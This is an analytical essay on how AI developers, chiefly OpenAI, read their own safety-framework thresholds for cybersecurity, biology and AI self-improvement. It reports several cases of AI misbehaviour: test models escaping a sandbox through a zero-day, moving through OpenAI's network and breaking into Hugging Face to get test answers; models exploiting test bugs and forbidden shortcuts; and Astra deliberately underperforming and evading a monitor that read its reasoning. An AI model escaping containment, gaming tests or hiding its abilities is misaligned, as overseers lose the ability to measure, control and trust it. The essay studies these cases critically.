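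The browser exploit comes closest to meeting this second condition, because Astra went from a general goal to running commands on a computer. But it is debatable whether an exploit for one program is a "strategy" for a cyberattack. The operating-system exploit fits less well because it works only for someone who already has access to the machine, so it would be one step in an attack.

OpenAI also had results from Irregular on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out attacks with many stages. Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. These results support the claim that Astra can carry out attacks "end-to-end", but they can't establish that it can do so against "hardened" targets, since Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones.

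Better evidence for the condition on attacks arrived in December, three months after the finding. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI planted no route into the network and gave it stronger security controls than the network that Sol had often defeated. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, by Constantin (2026), adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. AISI worked with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

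GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models worked without help. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its simulated networks before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

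These results fit the wording of the condition on attacks fairly well. The models found their own routes, which supports applying the words "devise" and "novel", and they worked without human help. Using a simulated network is also consistent with the wording, since "real-world" appears only in the condition on exploits.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the test network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A reader who thinks a hardened target must have active defenders would conclude that AISI hasn't tested the condition yet. The head start is a problem on any reading, because breaking into a well-defended company includes getting the first access. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, which is appropriate for measuring what a model can do, but the results don't show what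 an ordinary customer could do with it.

Zero Energy can't have influenced the decision in September. It makes the conclusion more credible in hindsight, but it doesn't show how OpenAI interpreted its own words at the time. Knowing that would also help classify future models. A model that could find flaws but not run attacks would also be Critical if OpenAI relied on the condition about exploits, but might not be if it relied on the one about attacks.

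### How OpenAI reworded the threshold

OpenAI's announcement paraphrased the threshold more loosely, referring to "well-protected" systems and no "person guiding each step". It introduced this paraphrase with the words "meaning that", so readers could take it as a definition of the threshold. Astra's system card has nearly the same sentence near the start of its overview and gives the exact text of both conditions much later.

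The paraphrase fits the expert-led tests better than the threshold's original wording does. The experts supervised Astra and made one further request, but they didn't guide its steps. The paraphrase clearly allows that request, which is open to dispute under the original wording. "Well-protected" also sounds easier to satisfy than "hardened", and readers wouldn't expect a well-protected system to have every optional setting turned on. The paraphrase covers only the condition on exploits, which may hint at the condition OpenAI had in mind.

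OpenAI used stricter wording in its July summary for Sol, writing that Sol couldn't carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". "Autonomous" is closer in meaning to "without human intervention" than "without a person guiding each step" is. The difference in wording probably didn't affect either result, since Sol had produced no complete exploit with or without guidance. But someone who read only the two summaries would think OpenAI had applied different standards to the two models.

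### What was lost with VulnLMP

By September, OpenAI had retired VulnLMP. It also dropped two of its tests for the High level, explaining that models now scored too well on them for the results to be informative. It did not give this reason for retiring VulnLMP, and wrote only that the automated tests and the expert-led assessments had replaced it.

The most obvious loss is a direct comparison between Astra and Sol, since OpenAI reported no VulnLMP result for Astra and no result for Sol in the expert-led tests. Sol might have done better with 64 additional agents and the conditions that Astra had, or Astra might have done worse in VulnLMP. Other tests partly make up for this. OpenAI ran both models on Sandbox Bench, Irregular on FrontierCyber and AISI on Zero Energy, and Astra did far better than Sol each time.

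VulnLMP also required proof from a verifier, under rules that OpenAI had described before Astra's results were public. In the expert-led tests, OpenAI's own staff validated the results. They could presumably recognize a working exploit, but outsiders know less about what they required as proof than about VulnLMP's rules. VulnLMP was also a search for new flaws in real products, whereas most of the automated tests that replaced it start from known flaws. In each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges, for example, the model has to turn a known flaw into an exploit. Another replacement, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. This skill helps in finding zero-days, but a model could have it and still find none.

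In July, OpenAI had listed VulnLMP as its test for Critical and put three others under "informational". Astra's system card also dropped this division for cybersecurity, so a reader can't tell how much weight each result had. OpenAI went back to dividing the tests in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section for evaluations that "inform the assessment" of Critical cybersecurity capabilities and another for additional tests.

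### The case that the finding was sound

Although OpenAI changed its tests, Astra did what Sol had failed to do. In July, OpenAI wanted a complete, working exploit against hardened software that people use. Astra produced one for the official release of a browser and another for an operating system. OpenAI held both models to much the same standard for exploits, and the new tests were stricter about human guidance than VulnLMP appears to have been.

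The finding was also cautious. Every test result is a lower bound on a model's capability, and each exploit took Astra less than two days. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen the only two well-protected products that Astra could defeat. A developer that waited for many exploits, each against a fully protected system and without any input from its staff, might have a very dangerous model before the threshold applied. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer the opposite finding, since this one delayed Astra's development and release.

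A skeptic could accept all of this and still object to the word "meets". OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, when it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The evidence clearly supported that position, and OpenAI could have kept it instead of claiming that two expert-led successes and a mixed set of other tests amounted to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The public evidence falls short on the strictest reading of that phrase, but it is probably enough on a reading that considers the threshold's purpose, and AISI's later results make the finding easier to defend.

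Reading the threshold generously has a drawback, because Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. If a model can reach it with a few exploits against ordinary releases, the framework has no higher level for a later model that can defeat hundreds of fully protected systems. OpenAI would have to describe that difference some other way.

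## Where have outsiders read OpenAI's words differently?

Outsiders had twice challenged OpenAI's reading of its own framework before the company classified Astra as Critical. In February 2026 they argued over a duty that applies at the High level in cybersecurity, and in July over whether a model had already reached Critical. When OpenAI paused some training in August, the company's meaning of "halt" also became unclear.

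### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, because the model had reached the passing score on all three of OpenAI's early-warning "canary" tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded and wrote on X that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).

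The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at this level. California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

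OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

### What the framework requires

The cybersecurity entry in OpenAI's framework is in a table with separate columns for the threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the risk column, in the warning about models that could bypass OpenAI's own safeguards.

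The duty is in the safeguard column, where OpenAI requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This column doesn't mention autonomy.

A separate table covers capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories".

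The critics' reading is the simpler one. OpenAI put one condition on the duty, large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as a second. The row in the other table also makes a High rating the trigger for a report.

OpenAI has a better textual defense than it gave in its note. The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighboring column. At the High level, only the cybersecurity entry requires safeguards against misalignment, and the only risk there that clearly comes from a misaligned model involves long-range autonomy. A model without such autonomy doesn't pose that risk, so it arguably doesn't need the safeguard. The other table is also less decisive than it looks, because its column of responses is headed "Potential response" and the row could describe what OpenAI would do once a High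 model showed long-range autonomy.

However, the framework's appendix favors the critics' reading. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the duty. On OpenAI's reading, the duty doesn't apply to a model without autonomy, so the claim would serve no purpose in the only table entry that refers to this part of the appendix.

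The two readings set different burdens of proof. If lack of autonomy satisfies the duty, OpenAI has to demonstrate it with tests and write it up in a report, whereas if it removes the duty, OpenAI only has to believe that the model lacks autonomy.

This particular duty also depends on "large-scale internal deployment", meaning how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model. The framework doesn't define "large-scale". Much of the argument was about the model's public release, which does not trigger this duty. OpenAI described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex with its standard scaffolds. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), also quotes the company saying that its Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. This internal use was probably large-scale, and OpenAI did not argue otherwise in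 its note.

If the duty applied, OpenAI had not met it through monitoring. The company had monitored internal use for five months, but it reviewed the model's actions only after the model had taken them. It admitted that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report, though it thought the results suggested that the model had a low tendency toward misalignment.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

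OpenAI's reading helps the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no established scores to measure it against.

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was inconsistent, since it had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out, and it could not rule out long-range autonomy either. Mowshowitz added that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also investigated the company's explanations and found them unconvincing. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

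OpenAI could reply that the model had passed the canary tests, which gave it a specific reason for caution about cybersecurity, and that it had no comparable warning about autonomy. It lacked one partly because it had never set an autonomy score that would count as a warning.

The test results gave mixed evidence of the model's autonomy. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to restart it. But it completed 12 of the 15 attacks in OpenAI's own simulated networks, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult problems over tens of hours.

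OpenAI's definitions also make it hard to see how the company could dismiss long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex while leaving open whether the model had High-level cyber abilities. Under the framework, long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to act alone for long enough to realize a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyber operations at the High level. A model with that ability would have long-range autonomy almost by definition, except perhaps where an attack also required it to deceive people.

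OpenAI's position is therefore weak on either reading of the framework. OpenAI probably did not do the work needed to show that the model was safe to use internally. That doesn't mean the model was dangerous, because OpenAI had rated it High only as a precaution.

The timing of the clarification also counts against OpenAI. The company announced its "intended meaning" together with the first model that this meaning would exempt. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. OpenAI may have been sincere, but an explanation from 2025, when it wrote the framework, would be better evidence of its intent. Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's research, notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

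### Did the Hugging Face break-in show Critical capability?

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters turned off to get an accurate result. The models worked in a sandbox whose only connection to the internet was an internal service that fetched software from public libraries. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, the models found a zero-day vulnerability in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in to get them.

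GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released took part in the break-in. OpenAI had ruled out the Critical level for Sol on 9 July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, published on 25 July, Nolan (2026) asked outsiders whether the break-in showed otherwise.

Calvin said that it "looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before going any further.

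Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project (the article spells the name "Johnson"), thought "a plain reading" of the threshold led to the same conclusion. Johnston's reasons were that the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, was more cautious. He said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

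OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August OpenAI repeated that it had assessed earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High. It didn't name the unreleased model or explain why the break-in had not changed its view of Sol.

Johnston also saw a possible defense for OpenAI. The threshold's condition on exploits requires zero-days "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in the break-in were severe enough. Johnston suggested that a model might need to show something more serious, such as an exploit that gives control of an operating system's core. This is a gap in the critics' case, and the word "many" creates another, because a service inside OpenAI and some of Hugging Face's systems are not obviously "many" hardened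 critical systems.

The break-in fits the condition on attacks much better, and neither phrase appears there. The models started with a general goal, devised the attack themselves and carried it out from start to finish without help. The framework gives operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations, so the attack was probably novel in OpenAI's sense.

The critics' argument could fail on the word "hardened". Nolan describes the test environment as locked down, but OpenAI later had to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and reduce the standing privileges in its research systems. Mowshowitz (August 2026) called the earlier security "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the models escaped from a poorly protected network, which would be weaker evidence of Critical capability. None of the three critics explained how well Hugging Face had protected its systems.

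The framework's description of the Critical risk supports the critics, because it mentions attacks on "OpenAI infrastructure" as a possible route to catastrophe. In February, OpenAI relied on the same column to argue for a narrower duty. If the risk column can narrow a duty, it should also be able to inform how broadly people read a threshold. The critics have the reverse problem, because their strongest argument in February relied on the literal text of the safeguard column, but the literal words "many" and "all severity levels" count against them in July.

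### Should an incident outweigh a test?

OpenAI bases a classification on all the available evidence, including a real break-in, and its framework has no rule giving the planned tests priority. One success can outweigh many failures when the threshold is about what a model can do.

In OpenAI's July tests, Sol failed to produce a complete exploit for widely used, hardened software such as browsers. A model could fail at that and still break into an internal service that few people had ever tried to attack. The break-in would therefore contradict the July finding only if its targets were about as well protected as the software in the tests.

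One advantage of an incident as evidence is that it involves real systems. In this case, nobody chose the target for the models or gave them hints, so "without human intervention" is less of a problem than in the later tests of Astra. Turning off the safety filters doesn't weaken the evidence, because OpenAI's policy is to measure capability with models that almost never refuse.

A particular model's abilities are harder to judge from an incident than from a test. Testers can run one model at a time and repeat the test, but two models took part in the break-in. If the unreleased model did the difficult parts, the incident is weak evidence of what Sol can do. OpenAI later tested Sol on hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment that contained forbidden shortcuts. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to use them in 56% of the tests. That shows Sol was willing to attack the wrong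 target, but the Critical threshold is about ability.

The break-in should therefore have led OpenAI to reconsider its finding on Sol, but not necessarily to reverse it. Tests by Irregular and AISI are consistent with leaving Sol at High, since both found that Sol had trouble with better-protected targets.

Calvin, however, was talking about the unreleased model, which OpenAI's published finding of 9 July did not cover. OpenAI had extended its conclusion about Sol to two smaller models because they were weaker, but that reasoning can't work for a more capable one. OpenAI had published no test of the unreleased model for the incident to outweigh, and the break-in was the best public evidence of what the model could do. The framework can apply before release, because it covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI should at least have published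 a classification and its reasons, as Wildeford asked.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston argued that a model that had worked on its own for days "clearly" had it, and asked where the safeguards were. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a High model is deployed internally at large scale, and OpenAI could answer that the break-in happened during a test, not in a deployment of that kind. OpenAI describes adding monitoring before it put a long-horizon model, one that can work alone for long periods, back into internal use. When it replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the rest low in severity.

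A Critical rating would have closed this gap, because OpenAI promises safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. The same promise covers models that OpenAI has "forecasted to reach" that level. If OpenAI had expected the unreleased model to become Critical, it should have protected the tests too.

### What did OpenAI promise to halt?

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. In August, the company instead wrote about "pacing" its work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

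These are the pauses and restarts that OpenAI described in August and September:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | A limited and more secure way to run code, restored "fairly quickly" |
| For two weeks after the break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Smaller-scale work afterwards, under stricter controls |
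| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | Work on Astra that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads, all still on hold | Some training and testing of Astra |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs, still on hold on 1 September | The large run |

Mowshowitz concluded in August that the delays did not fully pause frontier training or other development, but were not "cheap talk" either. Altman had said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delays would affect "further-out releases".

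Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began, what it covered and what could end it.

On a strict reading, the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's own practice supports this reading, since in February it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that level. On a lenient reading, the duty began on 1 September, when OpenAI found that Astra met the threshold. The text gives this reading some support, because when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold and there is no formal decision yet, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards and does not mention a halt.

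The phrase "further development" leaves out what is being developed. It presumably refers to the model that has reached Critical, but it could also include that model's successors. The large run was for "future versions of Astra", so a strict reader would expect it to stop as well. Even a strict reader should allow safety testing, because OpenAI can't work out which safeguards are adequate without studying the model. But OpenAI continued some training of Astra throughout August and did not say this training was only for safety.

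The word "specified" weakens the promise because OpenAI can specify a safeguard without building it, although other parts of the framework do require working safeguards during the development of a Critical model. On a lenient reading, the list of controls that OpenAI announced on 7 August was enough, and the halt lasted less than a day, since the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical. A strict reader would want a written standard for Critical at least as detailed as the framework's two pages of security controls for High. OpenAI had published no such standard by 28 August. Its 18 August statement also suggests that the list was incomplete on 7 August, since the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over several weeks.

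The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI kept the promise. It followed the break-in, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI did not publish the exact dates, so the pause may have ended before the company had any doubts about Astra's level. The hold on the large run lasted longer, but its cause is unclear too. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a separate concern from the Critical threshold.

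Restarting the large run on 28 August is easy to defend on the lenient reading. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and it did not announce its finding on Astra until four days later. OpenAI did more than this reading requires, because it held back a run for future models and implemented controls instead of only specifying them.

On the strict reading, OpenAI broke its promise. On 7 August it could not rule out the Critical level and had not finished defining its new requirements, but it was still training Astra. The restart made this worse, because OpenAI returned to its largest run without publishing a Critical standard. The ordinary meaning of "halt" supports this reading, since people don't usually say they have halted something when part of it continues.

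The case for the lenient reading depends mostly on the difference between "cannot rule out" and "meets". If that difference postpones the duty, a developer can keep training a model while preparing safeguards, announce the finding once they are ready, and never have to halt.

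## How do developers choose the score that stands for the words?

OpenAI published no passing score for the tests behind its finding that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, but in biology and AI self-improvement it compares models with indicative thresholds. It has based those thresholds on how well human experts perform, what experts think a dangerous score would be, and tasks from a researcher's job. When tests have stopped being informative, developers have also relied on the judgment of their own staff.

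### Measuring what experts can do

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give "meaningful assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI thinks novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, such as knowing why an experiment failed, so it gives models troubleshooting questions and compares their scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
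|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published lab procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Most common expert answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab procedures | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36% | 48% | 63% |

For hands-on knowledge, the threshold is the score a person would get by always giving the experts' most common answer. Each of the other three thresholds is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, which only one expert in five beats.

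The word "meaningful" doesn't imply the 80th percentile. Someone worried about novices could argue for the average expert's score instead, since an average virologist on call would already help a beginner greatly. The average expert scored 22% on the virology questions, so Astra passes with either threshold. On published procedures, Astra scored below the 80th percentile but might have passed a lower threshold.

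How developers score refusals matters more. Astra declined to answer many of the questions on hands-on knowledge, and it passes that test only if refusals don't count as failures. OpenAI counts them as correct because a model that refuses may still know the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, excludes refused questions from its scores. Astra would score about 86% by that method (the 63.33% of questions it got right divided by the 73.33% it answered), which is also above the threshold.

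Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI added that studies in which people do real laboratory work with a model's help might change this conclusion. It also thinks two of the three tests may be saturated, meaning that models now do too well for the scores to distinguish between them.

These thresholds have the advantage of coming from measurements, so other researchers could check them by giving the same questions to similar experts. But the groups of experts are small, and with 12 people the 80th percentile depends on the best two or three. The questions can also change while the threshold stays the same. The virology test had 350 questions in July and 322 in September, and the threshold was 31% both times.

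### Asking experts where the line should be

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. An expert's own score is less useful as a baseline here, because the threshold depends partly on what a model adds to an expert's abilities.

OpenAI instead tests whether models can predict the results of laboratory experiments, an ability that could reduce the trial and error in designing something new. It introduced three such tests with Astra, all based on unpublished data, and kept one from earlier system cards. For each new test, OpenAI wrote that setting an indicative threshold "is difficult". It chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For one test, it also used a statistical baseline built from earlier experimental results.

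| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging (the older test) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The best scores for cell entry and co-evolution come from a version of Astra that almost never refuses.

OpenAI's two thresholds of 0.60 aren't equally demanding. The packaging score is a rank correlation, which measures how well the model ranks the results. The protein score is R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. An R² of 0.60 requires an ordinary correlation of at least √0.60, or about 0.77.

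None of Astra's scores reached its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need Critical safeguards in biology. The exact threshold made little difference for protein function and cell entry, because Astra would still have missed both thresholds if OpenAI had set them 30% lower. But on the packaging test, a threshold 12% lower would have been low enough for Astra to reach.

The system card gives the number of experts but not their individual answers, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. Suppose half of them had chosen 0.45 for protein function and the other half 0.75. The average would be 0.60, which none of them chose, and Astra's 0.40 would be just below the threshold that half of them chose. If all 14 had answered between 0.58 and 0.62, readers could be much more confident in the same 0.60 threshold.

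### Does a low score rule anything out?

A score below the threshold is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have scored above it. OpenAI argues that its protein test is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited Critical capabilities. This argument is reasonable if a model can't create a new threat without the skill being tested. It is weaker if an expert or specialized software could supply that skill while the model helped with something else. OpenAI lists other bottlenecks, including creative ideas, laboratory help and automation, and the four tests don't measure these directly.

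The packaging test may be unable to register improvement. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, and then Astra scored 0.528. The three models may be equally good at the task, but there may also be a problem with the test, such as data too noisy for anyone to reach 0.600. A simple prediction program scores 0.288, which shows that the test gives a poor method a low score. It would be more useful to have evidence that a worryingly good method would score high.

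Two tests that OpenAI has now retired show that a poor test can have a sensible threshold. In July, OpenAI had drawn on a survey of 20 experts to set thresholds of 30% and 90%. In the test with the 30% threshold, the model had to find the one candidate in five that worked. OpenAI wanted a fairly high score because errors compound over a long project. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 30% per step, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. This reasoning supports a high threshold but not 30% in particular, and a laboratory that can repeat failed steps could manage with a lower score.

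The 90% threshold was how often a model's designs had to beat those of a free program. OpenAI set it that high because the program is simple and anyone can get it, so beating it occasionally would mean little.

In September, OpenAI found faults in both tests. In the first, some early versions of its models had worked out that only one of the five candidates was correct, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. The second used another AI model's predictions to grade the designs, so a model could have scored high by learning to copy the grader's mistakes. Astra scored 0% on the first test and 11% on the second, below Sol on both. The faults could have inflated a score, so they don't explain why Astra's scores were so low.

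A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. OpenAI did not report that Astra had deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. But indicative thresholds are meant to catch dangerous models, and they would fail to catch one that hid its abilities.

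Mowshowitz had this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra but still doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology. That view is consistent with outside tests in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which found "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. These results don't depend on where OpenAI's 14 experts set the threshold, although a model that underperformed on purpose could mislead SecureBio too.

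### Turning a job description into a benchmark

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The fixed baseline year stops the threshold from rising with each new model.

The rest of the description is hard to test. "Mid-career" could mean five years of experience or fifteen, and "highly performant" is no more precise. The threshold also concerns a model's effect on research, while a benchmark measures whether it can complete particular tasks.

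One benchmark OpenAI uses consists of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI considers debugging a key skill because bugs waste computing power and delay results. It also expects progress in debugging to show up early, since the work often requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new.

Astra scored 78.05%, which is 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold, the score it would treat as a sign of High capability, but didn't say what the threshold was. It could be anywhere from 33 bugs (80.5%), one more than Astra's score, to all 41. Readers therefore can't judge whether Astra came close to the threshold.

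A comparison with people would help, but the benchmark doesn't readily provide one. It contains only bugs that OpenAI's researchers eventually fixed, so their success rate is 100% by construction. Many researchers fixed those bugs, and each was probably familiar with the experiment involved. A single mid-career engineer who had to fix all 41 bugs might do worse than Astra.

Even with a perfect human baseline, the score would not fully measure what the threshold describes. A model that fixes 32 of 41 bugs in ten minutes each and admits that it can't fix the other nine could save researchers more time than an assistant who fixes all 41 but takes two days for each. If the model instead proposed convincing but wrong fixes for those nine, and researchers lost a week to each, its score would be the same, but it might be worse than having no assistant.

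OpenAI ran four other self-improvement tests on Astra, covering tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. For the speed-up task, it gives the best human solution as a reference point, which scores 72.38% on a scale from no improvement to training that takes no time. But it warns that success in such a small set-up doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the largest scale. The reference point is clear, but it comes from a task quite different from the job in the threshold.

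Benchmarks can also stop being useful. In July, OpenAI replaced two older self-improvement tests. Models had begun to saturate one of them, and the other included problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. If 15% of a test's problems can't be solved, no model can reach a 90% threshold, however capable it is.

### Relying on judgment

Less than eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not reach that level. OpenAI listed the tests behind this assessment separately from the informational ones, as it did for cybersecurity.

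OpenAI's public explanation, however, described the model's impact, not its scores. In the release announcement, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), the company wrote that the rating "reflects our assessment" that the model is equivalent to giving every researcher "an additional, highly capable research engineer as an assistant", relative to 2024. This wording is close to the threshold's but omits "mid-career". Both a talented beginner and an engineer with thirty years' experience could be "highly capable", so the paraphrase could be easier or harder to satisfy than the original.

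An assessment of impact can cover things a debugging score misses, such as how much supervision a model needs, but it is harder for outsiders to check. In this case OpenAI had little to gain from its answer, and Mowshowitz praised the company for "admitting this rather than dodging".

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied on its staff more openly in February 2026. Its safety framework at the time, a version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within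 three months, even with better scaffolding and tools.

People who work with a model every day see things that a benchmark can't easily measure, such as whether it keeps track of a project for weeks, notices when priorities change, or needs someone to check everything it does. They also know what entry-level researchers at the company do. The three-month allowance was sensible too, since better tools can improve a model after its release.

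But "drop-in replacement" isn't quite the same as "fully automate the work". A drop-in replacement takes over one person's job while everyone else works as before. A company could also automate all its entry-level work by reorganizing it, for example by having senior researchers give tasks to dozens of copies of a model. An employee could answer no to the survey question and still think automation of this kind was possible.

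The sample was also small. Even if the 16 were chosen at random, the absence of any yes answers would be compatible with as many as 17% of all staff believing that the model could replace a junior colleague. (At 17%, the chance of picking 16 people who all disagreed would be 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%.) The result was also easy to interpret because it was unanimous. If three of the 16 had said yes, Anthropic would have had to decide how many people it takes to make a crossing plausible, which is a question much like the one about "many".

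Outside evaluators have also had to use judgment when a score was unreliable. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone. Sol cheated so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, that METR did not regard the result as a robust measurement. OpenAI reports that METR instead considered other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Some of METR's evidence therefore came from the developer. Fully automating AI research is also a much higher bar than performing like a good assistant, so METR's judgment doesn't establish whether Sol was close to High.

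### Setting an alarm below the threshold

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. In 2025 it judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level, but not the level itself. A model reaches that level if it can significantly assist with high-impact attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind thought a later version might reach it within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

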